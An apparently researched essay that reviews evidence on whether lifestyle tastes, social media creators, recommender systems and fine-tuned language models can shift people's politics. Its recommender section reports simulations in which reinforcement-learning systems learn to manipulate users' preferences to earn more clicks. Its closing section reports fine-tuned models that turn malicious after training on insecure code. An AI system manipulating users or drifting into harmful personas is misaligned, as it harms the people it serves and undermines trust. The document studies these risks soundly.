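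None of these studies gave people an arbitrary taste, such as a liking for a drink or a style of music, and then measured their politics. The baseball group in England came closest, but the effect there was small and uncertain. The other NBC shows provide weaker evidence. When Mueller and Schwarz included *The Voice* or the obstacle-course contest *American Ninja Warrior* alongside *The Apprentice*, neither show's ratings had a significant link to the Republican vote. Each rating point for the medical drama *The Night Shift* was associated with a Republican vote 0.9 percentage points higher in 2020, but this was one of 14 such estimates, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance. Nobody assigned these shows at random either, so the lack of a link doesn't prove they had no effect.

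An arbitrary taste could still change a person's politics indirectly, through new friends or a trusted musician. But those people would supply the political content, and the effect would depend on who they were and whether they ever talked about politics, which someone who controlled only the person's playlist could not determine.

Even a large effect may be hard to direct toward a particular party. Berlusconi's channels helped his own party for five elections, but if the 2013 result is right, the same viewers were then more likely to vote for a populist party that opposed him. The channels may have made them more open to populists in general without making them loyal to him.

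## When a trusted lifestyle figure carries the politics

Someone who follows a cook for the recipes may keep listening when the cook brings up the minimum wage. An interest in cooking gives the cook an audience and some trust, but the political message comes from the cook. American campaigns already count on this. In 2024 the Democratic Party invited more than 200 creators to its national convention, and the podcaster Joe Rogan and several other online entertainers were thanked during Donald Trump's victory speech.

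### Following five new creators

In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested during that campaign whether creators change their followers' politics. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From mid-August to late December 2024, they encouraged most participants to follow five creators they did not already follow.

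The creators came from three pools of 20. Political creators covered the news from a progressive and often partisan point of view. Mostly apolitical creators usually posted about topics such as food, fashion or celebrities, but a programme called the Better Internet Initiative paid them to make about ten videos a year on climate, democracy, the economy or health. These videos carried liberal messages without backing a party. Non-political creators made content such as comedy sketches, travel videos and songs. A language model classified 77% of the political creators' videos as political, compared with 20% for the mostly apolitical creators and 10% for the non-political ones.

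Within each pool, a matching program picked five creators to suit each participant's interests. Some participants received only these recommendations, and some also got $1 for each creator they followed. Others could earn $20 in each of nine fortnightly quizzes about the non-political parts of the videos. Quiz participants reported watching 11 to 15 videos per creator, or roughly 60 in all. Recommendations alone raised viewing by only about a third as much, so the main results come from the quiz groups, which each began with about 360 people.

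Two other groups had no creators to follow. A control group received nothing, and a message group received fortnightly texts and emails summarising the issues the Better Internet Initiative had suggested to its creators. The researchers surveyed everyone in late October, just before the election, and again in January. Two of the five authors came from the initiative's side of the collaboration but had no access to the data.

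### What changed

The table shows how far each quiz group differed from the control group, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more liberal views, warmer feelings towards the party or more liberal donations.

| | Political creators | Mostly apolitical creators | Non-political creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy views, October | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Policy views, January | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
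| Feelings about Democrats, October | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Feelings about Republicans, October | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Donations, January | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Chmel and colleagues report that progressive creators moved their followers' policy views about 0.1 SD to the left around election time, compared with people who followed non-political creators. Most of that gap arose because the non-political group moved right. Neither progressive group differed significantly from the control group on policy views. The gap had closed by January.

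Donations provide the strongest evidence of a lasting effect. In the January survey, participants could direct $100 to one or two of ten organisations, or to none, knowing that the researchers would carry out 50 of these decisions, chosen at random. Four organisations were liberal, four conservative and two non-political. In the control group, 61% of people gave to a liberal organisation. The share was 13 percentage points higher among followers of mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among followers of political ones. The researchers summarise this as an increase of around 10 points over both the control group and the non-political group. But the share in the non-political group was itself about 6 points higher than in the control group, so the increases over the non-political group were only 7 and 3 points, and the 3-point increase could easily be due to chance.

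The evidence on voting is weaker. Followers of political creators were 3 points more likely than the control group to say they had voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, and 6 points more likely than followers of non-political creators. But in Senate races, they were 7 to 8 points less likely than followers of non-political creators to report voting for a Democrat. It is hard to see why the same videos would have opposite effects on two votes cast on the same day, and the researchers are cautious about the Harris result.

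The researchers found no significant effect on voter registration, turnout or protest for any of the creators, and they checked registration and turnout against official voter records where participants allowed it. But in October, followers of political creators were 19 points more likely to answer questions about current political news correctly than the control group, whose rate was 43%. Followers of mostly apolitical creators were 10 points more likely to answer correctly, even though they did not report following politics significantly more closely by January or notice any change in the political lean of their feeds.

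After the researchers corrected for 94 comparisons, the evidence was strongest for the gains in knowledge and the liberal donations. They put the risk of a false positive at up to 30% for the results on policy and party attitudes.

Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 73% guessed that the study was partly about creators' effect on political attitudes. To check this, the researchers identified people who had falsely claimed to have voted, and who might therefore be more inclined to try to please. The creators' estimated effects were nearly the same for them as for everyone else.

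### Did the messenger matter?

The messenger route requires that people respond to a political message partly because of who delivers it. The message group offers the most direct test, because it received bullet points on the same issues by text and email, without a creator. On an October index of policy views, party feelings and voting intentions, the message group was 0.03 SD more liberal than the control group, and followers of mostly apolitical creators were 0.04 SD more liberal. So just before the election, the creators had no clear advantage over the messages.

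In January, followers of mostly apolitical creators were 8 percentage points more likely than the message group to give to a liberal cause. The difference could reflect trust in the creators, but it could also arise because watching a dozen videos takes much more time and attention than reading a short email.

Chmel and colleagues make a different argument for trust. They argue that the mostly apolitical creators had more effect per political video. If participants watched political and non-political videos in the proportions that creators posted them, 60 videos from mostly apolitical creators would include about 12 political ones, and 60 from political creators would include about 46. The two groups of participants ended up with similar policy views, so each political video from a mostly apolitical creator seems to have had about four times the effect.

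This calculation assumes that 46 political videos have nearly four times the effect of 12, but people may change their minds after the first few videos and learn little from the rest. In that case, both groups would end up with similar views even if all the creators were equally persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of political videos from the same creators.

The effects are also too uncertain to divide in this way. In October, followers of mostly apolitical creators were 0.03 SD more liberal on policy than followers of political ones, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 SD less liberal to 0.15 SD more liberal. The result also depends on the comparison group. The researchers estimate that mostly apolitical creators were three times as persuasive per political video as political creators on attitudes towards the parties. That estimate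 seems to rest on a comparison with the non-political group, whose feelings about Democrats had worsened. Compared with the control group, mostly apolitical creators improved feelings about Democrats by only 0.01 SD and political creators by 0.05 SD, so the mostly apolitical creators had no advantage per video.

Even if the advantage is real, it might come from the content of the videos rather than from who presents them. The initiative checked the facts in its videos and kept them non-partisan, whereas 30% of the political creators' videos criticised the Republican Party. A calm explanation of health costs may persuade more people than a partisan attack, regardless of who presents it.

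Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more trustworthy than the political ones, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale in October and 0.29 in January. They did not feel significantly more connected to the apolitical creators, so the evidence for a stronger parasocial tie is weak. Creators had larger effects on people who rated them highly, but people may give high ratings to creators they already agree with. The researchers found a similar pattern, with more uncertainty, when they instead used ratings predicted from what they knew about participants before the experiment.

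The experiment may understate the influence of creators people have chosen and followed for years. Participants had known these creators for only a few months, and many watched at first because of the quizzes. Still, those who shared their YouTube histories kept watching several videos a week from these creators in the month after the quizzes ended.

### Why the non-political group moved right

The people assigned to non-political creators came closer to being randomly given a lifestyle taste than anyone in the earlier studies. They spent months following comedians, cooks and travellers who were new to them, and in October they were less liberal than the control group. If the comedy and cooking caused this, it would be evidence that lifestyle tastes change political views without a political message.

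Chmel and colleagues think the cause was extra time on social media. People in the quiz groups spent around 10% more time on it. The sample leaned Democratic, with 46% identifying with or leaning towards the Democrats and 26% towards the Republicans, so a politically balanced feed would be to the right of the typical participant. The researchers also suggest that conservative content may have been more persuasive than liberal content during that campaign, even if people saw equal amounts of each.

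Two facts support their reading. The language model rated the non-political creators' videos at the midpoint of a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, so the videos had no obvious lean that could explain the shift. The shift had also disappeared by January, as one might expect if it came from campaign material that stopped after the election.

But there are reasons for doubt. The control group reported spending about 20 hours a week on the three platforms before the election, so a 10% increase would be roughly two hours. Only 7.4% of the YouTube videos the control group watched were political. If the other platforms were similar, the extra time would have included about nine minutes of political video a week. The researchers acknowledge that Instagram and TikTok may have been more political than YouTube, and their classifier could miss political memes without speech. However, among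 people who shared their viewing histories, the researchers found no increase in the total number of videos watched. The histories were also politically balanced rather than right-leaning.

The shift is not entirely consistent. The clearest result is that the non-political group rated Harris about 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale. But its feelings about the Republican Party did not change significantly, and it was slightly more likely than the control group to report voting for a Democrat for the Senate. The shift in policy views was barely significant, and it stopped being significant when the researchers adjusted for more of the participants' characteristics.

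Chance may therefore explain some of the shift, as may the extra time participants spent on social media or the television they gave up for it. The lifestyle videos seem a less likely cause because none of their measured content leans right, but the experiment can't rule them out, since everyone in this group got both the new creators and the extra time. A better test would include another group paid to spend the same extra time on the accounts they already followed.

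### Chefs who posted about a war

In the experiment, many followers of mostly apolitical creators discovered them when the creators were already making political videos. A creator who suddenly turns to politics takes a bigger risk, because longtime followers came for other content.

In the conference paper *Food for Thought*, Eunji Kim and Erin York studied millions of Instagram posts and comments from before and after the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed. They found that cooking accounts with cultural ties to the conflict began to mix political messages with recipes. Those posts drew more engagement than posts only about food and reached a larger and more varied audience, but followers who had been loyal before the war became less engaged.

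The latest version of *Unexpected Voices* (2026) adds that loyal followers withdrew more when chefs posted more intensely about politics. Even an audience that shared the chef's politics withdrew, which is hard to explain by disagreement alone and suggests that some people followed the chefs only for recipes.

Higher engagement can therefore be a misleading measure of influence. Suppose 1,000 people regularly comment on a chef's posts. After she starts writing about the war, 300 of them stop commenting and 600 new people join, mostly because they already agreed with her. She now has 1,300 commenters and a more political audience, but no one has changed their mind.

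Kim and York became more sceptical as the work developed. The conference abstract presents political cooking posts as a new way to inform people who avoid the news, but *Unexpected Voices* concludes that such posts change who is in the audience and do not give people a new way to learn about politics by accident. That is a serious problem for the messenger route, which relies on the followers most attached to a chef.

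The study measured comments and other engagement, not opinions. A follower who stops commenting may still watch the videos and be persuaded by them.

The results are compatible with the creator experiment. Participants in the quiz groups had a financial reason to keep watching, while the chefs' followers were free to leave. A bitterly divisive war is also likely to drive away more followers than a non-partisan video about health insurance.

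Audiences can also influence creators. The Loop, a political science blog, describes how Instagram users engaged more with pro-Palestinian and anti-war posts, which encouraged influencers to make more of them. A cooking influencer who posts what gets the most engagement may end up expressing her audience's politics.

### Strangers with the same tastes

Sharing a few tastes with someone may also make people more open to that person's politics. *Reducing opinion polarization* (Balietti, Getoor and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a large experiment. A program matched participants with one another, varying how much they had in common outside politics and whether they agreed on a contentious political topic. Each participant first saw a computer-generated social media profile that highlighted the non-political features they shared with their match. They then read a short, personal essay in which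 the match argued for a position on the topic.

According to Penn Today's *Want to reduce political polarization?*, feeling closer to the source of a political message can make people more open to opposing views. But participants' sense of closeness fell much more after they encountered someone with opposite views than it rose after they encountered someone with similar ones.

So a shared love of hiking might make someone listen more fairly to a stranger's views on taxes, but that goodwill can fade quickly if they dislike the argument. This fits the chefs' experience, although their followers had a much stronger tie to them than a shared hobby.

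In this experiment, the political message came from the essay, not from the shared features. But the result suggests that political messages could be more persuasive if they came from someone who seems to share the reader's tastes. Doing this for millions of people would require information about each person's tastes and enough suitable messengers.

It also lends some support to the copying models' doubtful assumption that agreeing about music makes a person more persuasive about politics. But participants in this experiment saw a list of their similarities just before the essay, whereas in ordinary life people may not notice or remember what they have in common.

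### How much politics lifestyle audiences already see

Measuring the effect of a political message in a cooking feed requires knowing how much politics the feed already contains. In the creator experiment, about one in ten videos from the supposedly non-political creators was political under a broad definition that included current affairs and public policy, slightly more than the 7.4% in the control group's ordinary YouTube viewing. The median person in the control group watched 930 videos between mid-August and late December, which would include about 70 political ones at the 7.4% rate. The experiment added only about a dozen political videos to the viewing of people who followed mostly apolitical creators.

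Participants in the control group thought that about half of their social media content was political, far more than the classifier's 7.4%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 7.4% covers only YouTube. People may also remember political posts better than other posts, or count a post as political when the classifier did not.

In the Reuters Institute's 48-market survey, *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026), 27% of respondents said they got information from news creators each week. When asked to name some, people in several northern European countries often mentioned entertainment and lifestyle influencers who discuss the news only occasionally, such as the Dutch entertainer Enzo Knol.

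People usually follow these creators in addition to other news sources. In the United States, 15% of respondents said creators met all or most of their news needs, and only 3% used no other source. The wider public often considers creators less trustworthy and less impartial than traditional news media. French people aged 18 to 24 take the opposite view, so an approach that works with young adults may fail with older ones.

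### Paid messengers and invented ones

The Better Internet Initiative is an organised effort to reach people through lifestyle creators. It supported more than 100 of them in 2024, and the experiment measured the effects of some of their videos. Chmel and colleagues note that authorities in Colorado, Oklahoma and Minneapolis also enlisted creators with small followings to promote vaccines or counter misinformation, and that groups on both left and right sponsor posts about their causes.

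It is often hard to tell who is paying creators. The researchers could not reliably count campaign payments to them in 2024, because the US Federal Election Commission does not require enough disclosure. They also cite a coordinated TikTok campaign in Romania that broke the European Union's disclosure rules.

Foreign governments can also hire creators openly. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a filing by a firm called Bridges Partners under the US foreign agents law. The firm stated that Israel's government had hired it to recruit and pay influencers, and described part of the work as promoting "cultural interchange". The filing is good evidence of an attempt to reach an audience through popular figures, but it doesn't show what the influencers posted or whether they changed anyone's opinion.

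An organiser could also use AI to invent a lifestyle creator with a face and a life story. The organiser wouldn't need to find a real person willing to deliver the message, and could run many such personas at once. The creator experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because all its creators were real people who had already built followings, typically in the hundreds of thousands. Viewers might trust a convincing persona just as much, at least until someone exposed it as fake.

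An invented cook would still have to attract viewers. Even with established creators and well-matched recommendations, the researchers got participants to watch many videos only by offering each of them up to $180 in quiz prizes.

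## Whether a recommender or assistant could shift tastes enough to matter

A company that runs a recommender system doesn't have to pay people to watch a cook, because it can put the cook at the top of their screens. Whether it could also move votes by changing tastes, without showing anyone political content, depends on four premises:

1. The system can identify which tastes go with which political side.
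2. It can change people's tastes.
3. People whose tastes change also change their political views.
4. These changes last, and they add up across users instead of cancelling out.

The first premise has good support, since GPT-4o could guess the party of about four in five partisan Reddit users from what they wrote outside political forums. Support for the third is less complete. Trading shares and early access to Berlusconi's channels seem to have changed people's politics, but nobody has shown that an arbitrary taste, such as a liking for lattes, can.

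Recommendations would also have to shift the same tastes that affect political views. The best evidence that recommendations affect tastes comes from music and podcasts, while the best evidence that an activity affects politics comes from investing. Nobody has yet shown both effects for a single taste.

### Do recommendations change tastes?

A recommendation can change what someone plays this evening without changing what they like. One way to tell the difference is to stop the recommendations and see what people choose afterwards.

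Spotify ran an experiment that allows this comparison. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed data on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, all saw a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. About half saw podcasts that a program had picked using their music history. The others saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country.

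The personalised row increased podcast listening by 29%, mainly because more people tried a podcast at all. Once the experiment ended, the difference between the groups quickly shrank, and on some measures it disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that brief exposure to personalised recommendations does not affect what people listen to in the long run. But the experiment lasted two weeks, which is a short time to form a taste. Spotify also gave everyone the personalised row in late May, which could have hidden a lasting difference after that.

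A smaller, longer study, *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022), followed more than 300 Spotify users for six weeks. Each user chose a genre to explore and received playlists from it. By the end, the tracks they played most were slightly closer to that genre, with the average distance down by 0.03 on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. However, some people may have chosen a genre that already interested them, and playing the study's playlists may have counted towards their most-played tracks.

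The researchers randomly assigned users a first playlist of either songs typical of the genre or songs from the genre that resembled what they already liked. People who started with the typical songs moved further towards the genre, so a single playlist may have slightly affected what they listened to weeks later. Daily Spotify users changed less than others, probably because the playlists made up a smaller share of their listening.

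In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) gave 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music, a genre the participants did not know or like particularly well. Over 12 weeks, diverse recommendations made people more open to the genre and weakened the stereotypes they associated with it. If recommendations did the same for country music, liberals might come to enjoy it but also stop thinking of it as conservative, so the taste would lose some of its political meaning as it spread.

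One likely mechanism is the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a paper from the streaming service Deezer, found that the size of this effect depends on both the music and the listener.

In everyday use, recommender systems may do more to preserve tastes than to change them. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) found that Spotify users whose listening became more varied did so by moving away from the service's recommendations. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes the evidence on whether recommender systems reinforce existing preferences as mixed and inconclusive. Access to a large catalogue alone can have a lasting effect. People who switched to streaming were still hearing 32% more artists six months later, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How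 Spotify Broadens Your Musical Tastes*.

Companies may know more about this than outsiders do. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and noted that platforms routinely run their own experiments but restrict access to the results. Their list of effects on individual users covers social media, online shopping and services such as navigation, but not generative AI, so it is even less clear whether an assistant can change tastes. An assistant usually offers a few suggestions and can give reasons for them, so each suggestion might influence people more than a post in a feed does, but most people probably see far fewer suggestions than posts.

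### Simulated users who change

A conventional recommender system shows whatever a user is most likely to click on now. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward, so it can give up some clicks now to get more later. If some users are easier to please than others, it could increase its reward by making users easier to please.

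Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used a simulation with political posts to test whether a recommender could shift users' tastes. The recommender showed each simulated user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. A moderate left-wing user began with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing post, 25% for a centrist post and 10% for a right-wing one.

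The recommender learned to start with posts that revealed which side the user was on. If the user was left-wing, it then showed mainly right-wing posts for about a quarter of the session, even though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users.

This strategy worked because of a rule in the simulation. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, the program multiplied their chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1. If the factor were always 1.1, seven right-wing posts would raise the moderate left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 30% to 58%. Showing those seven posts instead of left-wing ones would lose about 1.4 clicks, but the next 15 left-wing posts would gain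 about 4.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore assumed that recommendations can polarise people, citing research on social media users. They found that a standard learning algorithm will discover and exploit such an effect without being instructed to polarise anyone. They also tested a simpler strategy, which showed random posts for a third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. This strategy earned about as many clicks as the learning algorithm, so the manipulation brought little benefit, yet repeated training kept producing it.

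Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ran a more abstract simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's preference was a position on a circle, with no stated political meaning. The researchers made users at some positions more predictable, and so easier to engage. They also assumed that users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see.

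The reinforcement-learning recommender drove users strongly towards one part of the circle. A version that did not plan ahead had the same effect, but much more weakly. The first scored 7.49 for engagement and the second 5.71. But the first system's recommendations were worthless when judged by the preferences users had started with, scoring −0.08, while the second's scored 1.99.

Penalising the system for moving users too far prevented the most extreme shifts. It also lowered the engagement score from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company would surely notice. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the recommender's incentive to manipulate users would lead to manipulation, and that real settings may differ.

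Neither simulation tests whether lifestyle content can change anyone's politics. A researcher could add that effect only by writing it into the rules, for example by making each fishing video turn a user slightly more conservative. The simulation could then show whether an algorithm would exploit the effect, but not whether real people respond to fishing videos that way.

### On purpose, by optimisation or by accident

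Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), considers an operator who manipulates users deliberately. Sparr rewarded simulated recommenders directly for polarising or depolarising users, but cautions that the thesis does not prove that anyone is doing this or that current methods would allow it.

An operator deliberately trying to shift real people's politics through their tastes would struggle to measure success, because votes are secret and the operator could not rely on politics inferred from tastes. It would have to survey users about their politics.

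An optimiser might find the effect without anyone intending it, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. This could happen only if users' politics affected whatever the system was trying to increase. A music service gains nothing from making a listener more conservative unless conservatives listen for longer or are easier to predict. Even then, the system would benefit only after it had changed a taste and that taste had changed the listener's politics. An algorithm would probably find easier ways to keep people listening.

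Tastes can also drift by accident, without any such reward. A streaming service might promote country music to everyone because it had signed a good deal with a record company, and any effect on politics would be unintended. The short-sighted recommender in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues also shifted its users' preferences without planning to.

A recommender could also steer people toward political content by accident. In the Spotify experiment, the program used people's music history to choose podcasts, and Spotify's podcast categories included news and politics. If country fans tend to like conservative podcasts, a program like this could recommend one to the woman who listens to country only because of her car radio. Holtz and colleagues did not report the podcasts' political leanings, so their study doesn't show whether this happened.

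### Do the effects last and add up?

Recommendations may have longer-lasting effects when they lead people to do something that stays in effect, such as following an account. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The chronological feed showed only posts from accounts that people followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered posts and added some from other accounts.

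Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative political activists. As a result, even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched.

Turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts they followed or on their political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's influence persists because people keep following the accounts it led them to. But users who were used to the algorithm and users who weren't had chosen their feeds before the study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

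A lifestyle recommendation could have a similarly lasting effect if it leads someone to subscribe to a creator or join a club. A song that an app plays for two weeks is easier to give up.

To change an election, the effects must also push people in the same direction. In the Spotify experiment, people who received personalised recommendations and tried podcasts each listened to a narrower range of them, but their choices differed more from one another's. If a system pushed conservatives towards conservative tastes and liberals towards liberal ones, it might deepen the divide without helping either party. To help one party, it would have to push most people the same way, including many who would rather watch or hear something else, and that would probably reduce engagement.

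### How large could the effect be?

Suppose half of a population likes camping, and a recommender system persuades another 10% of the population to like it. That would shift the taste by 0.2 SD, which is generous given how quickly the effect of Spotify's podcast row faded. Suppose also that liking camping has a correlation of 0.1 with conservative politics, entirely because camping makes people more conservative. The average person would then become 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 SD more conservative.

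We can translate this into votes by assuming that people's politics form a bell curve from left to right, and that everyone left of the midpoint votes Democratic and everyone right of it votes Republican. Near the midpoint, each 0.01 SD contains about 0.4% of people, so a rightward shift of 0.02 SD would move about 0.8% of people across it, turning a tied election into a Republican win by 50.8% to 49.2%.

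The result is similar in the earlier example of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, where 55% of people who like camping are Republicans, compared with 45% of those who don't. If camping caused the whole difference, one in ten new campers would become a Republican. New campers make up 10% of the population, so about 1% of the population would switch.

But the correlation is probably not entirely causal, since demographic traits, friends, values and the effect of politics on taste may all contribute to it. For many single tastes, the correlation is also closer to 0.05 than 0.1. The table shows how much these assumptions matter, using a shift of 0.2 SD in each taste throughout.

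| Assumptions | Shift in politics (SD) | People who switch sides, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One taste, correlation 0.1, all causal | 0.02 | 8 |
| One taste, correlation 0.1, one-fifth causal | 0.004 | 1.6 |
| One taste, correlation 0.05, one-fifth causal | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Twenty unrelated tastes, correlation 0.1, one-fifth causal | 0.08 | 32 |

The one-fifth figure is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the causal share, and for many tastes it may be zero. The figures also assume that every voter uses the system, so they would halve if only half did.

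The last row is less alarming than it looks because it requires a drastic change in how people live. If a system moved twenty unrelated tastes by 0.2 SD each in a conservative direction, the average person would end up with more conservative tastes overall than about 80% of people had before. Real tastes also overlap and compete for time, which would make it harder to move all twenty.

The effect could be larger for some people if a new hobby changes who they spend time with, such as a new camper who joins a club where nearly everyone is a Republican. But the app's owner would usually have little control over who they meet.

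A trusted messenger could also enlarge the effect. In the creator experiment, followers of progressive creators ended up about 0.1 SD to the left of followers of non-political ones, although most of that gap came from the non-political group moving right. Taken at face value, the gap would mean about 4% of followers switching sides. If a recommender system got one user in twenty to follow such a creator, about 2 in every 1,000 users would switch. That is slightly more than the 1.6 per 1,000 in the table, but the change would depend on the creators' political videos.

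### Open persuasion as a benchmark

Anyone who can steer what millions of people see could also show them political content, which seems to move political views much more effectively than changing their lifestyle preferences. In the X experiment, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of people who stayed on the chronological feed.

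This shift is six times the 0.02 SD in the camping example, and thirty times the estimate in which only a fifth of the link is causal. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks.

The algorithm promoted entertainment as well as politics. Posts from entertainment accounts made up 52% of the algorithmic feed and 42% of the chronological one, so entertainment could in principle have caused some of the shift. The political posts are a more likely cause, because people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, while the share of entertainment accounts they followed did not change significantly.

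Even so, the algorithm had no detectable effect on partisanship. A combined measure of party attachment and hostility towards the other party changed by 0.004 SD. Camping videos seem unlikely to change people's party loyalty in seven weeks if a feed with extra conservative content did not.

The experiment doesn't show whether anyone intended the feed to favour conservatives. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm prioritised right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform.

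Conversations with AI can also change political views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. In the United States, likely Trump voters who talked with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

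In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science the same year, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. A company that wanted to persuade people openly might therefore gain little from knowing their tastes. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

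Participants in such experiments agree to discuss politics, which many people would not do in ordinary life. Still, no one has shown that a change in musical taste can shift political opinions as much as a single conversation can.

### When people avoid or distrust political messages

Indirect influence might still matter if people ignored open persuasion. The X experiment suggests that some do, because the algorithm mainly affected Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The cooking accounts that posted about the war in Gaza also lost engagement from their loyal followers. Someone who would close a chatbot for praising a candidate might still accept its advice on where to go on holiday.

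Open persuasion has no effect on a person who never sees or believes political messages, so even a taste effect of 0.004 SD would be larger for that person. But an operator who wants to win an election cares about the total effect. If political content moves the people it reaches by 0.12 SD, a taste effect of 0.02 SD on everyone would match it only if the content missed five people in six. If only a fifth of the link between taste and politics is causal, the taste effect falls to 0.004 SD, and the content would have to miss 29 people in 30.

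Secrecy could make shifting tastes more attractive, even though it is a weaker method than political messaging. A company that feared a scandal, or a government whose name would discredit any message, might accept a much smaller effect to avoid leaving political content that others could find. The effect would also be less certain, because a taste that spreads to supporters of both parties might not move votes at all, or might move them in the wrong direction.

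## Language models that take on politics from non-political training data

Suppose a country radio station builds a chatbot for its listeners by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The examples are 100 answers in which a country music fan talks about songs. If a listener asks the chatbot about prison sentences, recent experiments suggest that its reply could be more conservative than it would have been without the extra training, even though none of the 100 answers mentions prison.

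Training a chatbot on data that expresses non-political lifestyle preferences might change the politics of its answers. The user's own preferences and politics may stay the same.

### How a few answers can suggest a whole character

Developers first train a language model to predict the next words in a large collection of text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's writing, such as traits, values and style. Inferring these characteristics makes the speaker's text easier to predict. For example, a model can predict the rest of a blogger's post about taxes more accurately if it can use what the blogger wrote about church, guns and music.

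Models do seem to learn which opinions go together. In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) used a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 controversial statements, which fell into nine clusters of related beliefs. They told models to play each respondent and compared the answers with the real ones. Giving a model one of the person's opinions made its answers more accurate on other statements in the same cluster, but generally not on statements from other clusters. Even within a cluster, one opinion helped little on partisan issues. With GPT-3.5, the average error on a scale from −3 to 3 fell only from 1.41 to 1.34 for partisan issues, compared with a fall from 2.58 to 1.26 for beliefs about ghosts.

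Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each new example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, and a hundred answers in a consistent voice provide more of it. They cite a December 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues in which training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were living in the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. The bird names don't imply anything about the number of states, but a person who used them would probably have lived when there were 38.

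The same idea could explain why a model trained to write insecure computer code may later express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious. When researchers changed the training requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, the broader bad behaviour did not appear. The code was essentially the same, but writing it on request does not suggest malice. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that traits can spread even from stories about human characters, which contain no assistant answers.

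People's tastes can be correlated with their political views without affecting those views. Correlation and cause are less distinct in a language model, because its political answers are predictions of what a character would say. If training on a taste changes which character the model simulates, it could also change the model's political answers, because that taste is correlated with certain politics in people.

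Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains. When Nature published the findings on insecure code in January 2026, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) noted that researchers still needed to find out why training on a narrow task spreads bad behaviour to other tasks.

### Training GPT-4.1 on music and economics

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) reports the most extensive test involving tastes. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. Two sets had the same 100 questions about music, but the answers suggested a conservative speaker in one and a progressive speaker in the other. Another pair had 150 questions about musical taste, answered by a snobbish lover of classical music in one set and a defender of popular music in the other. Three more sets had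 200 economics questions, answered from a right-wing, left-wing or balanced perspective.

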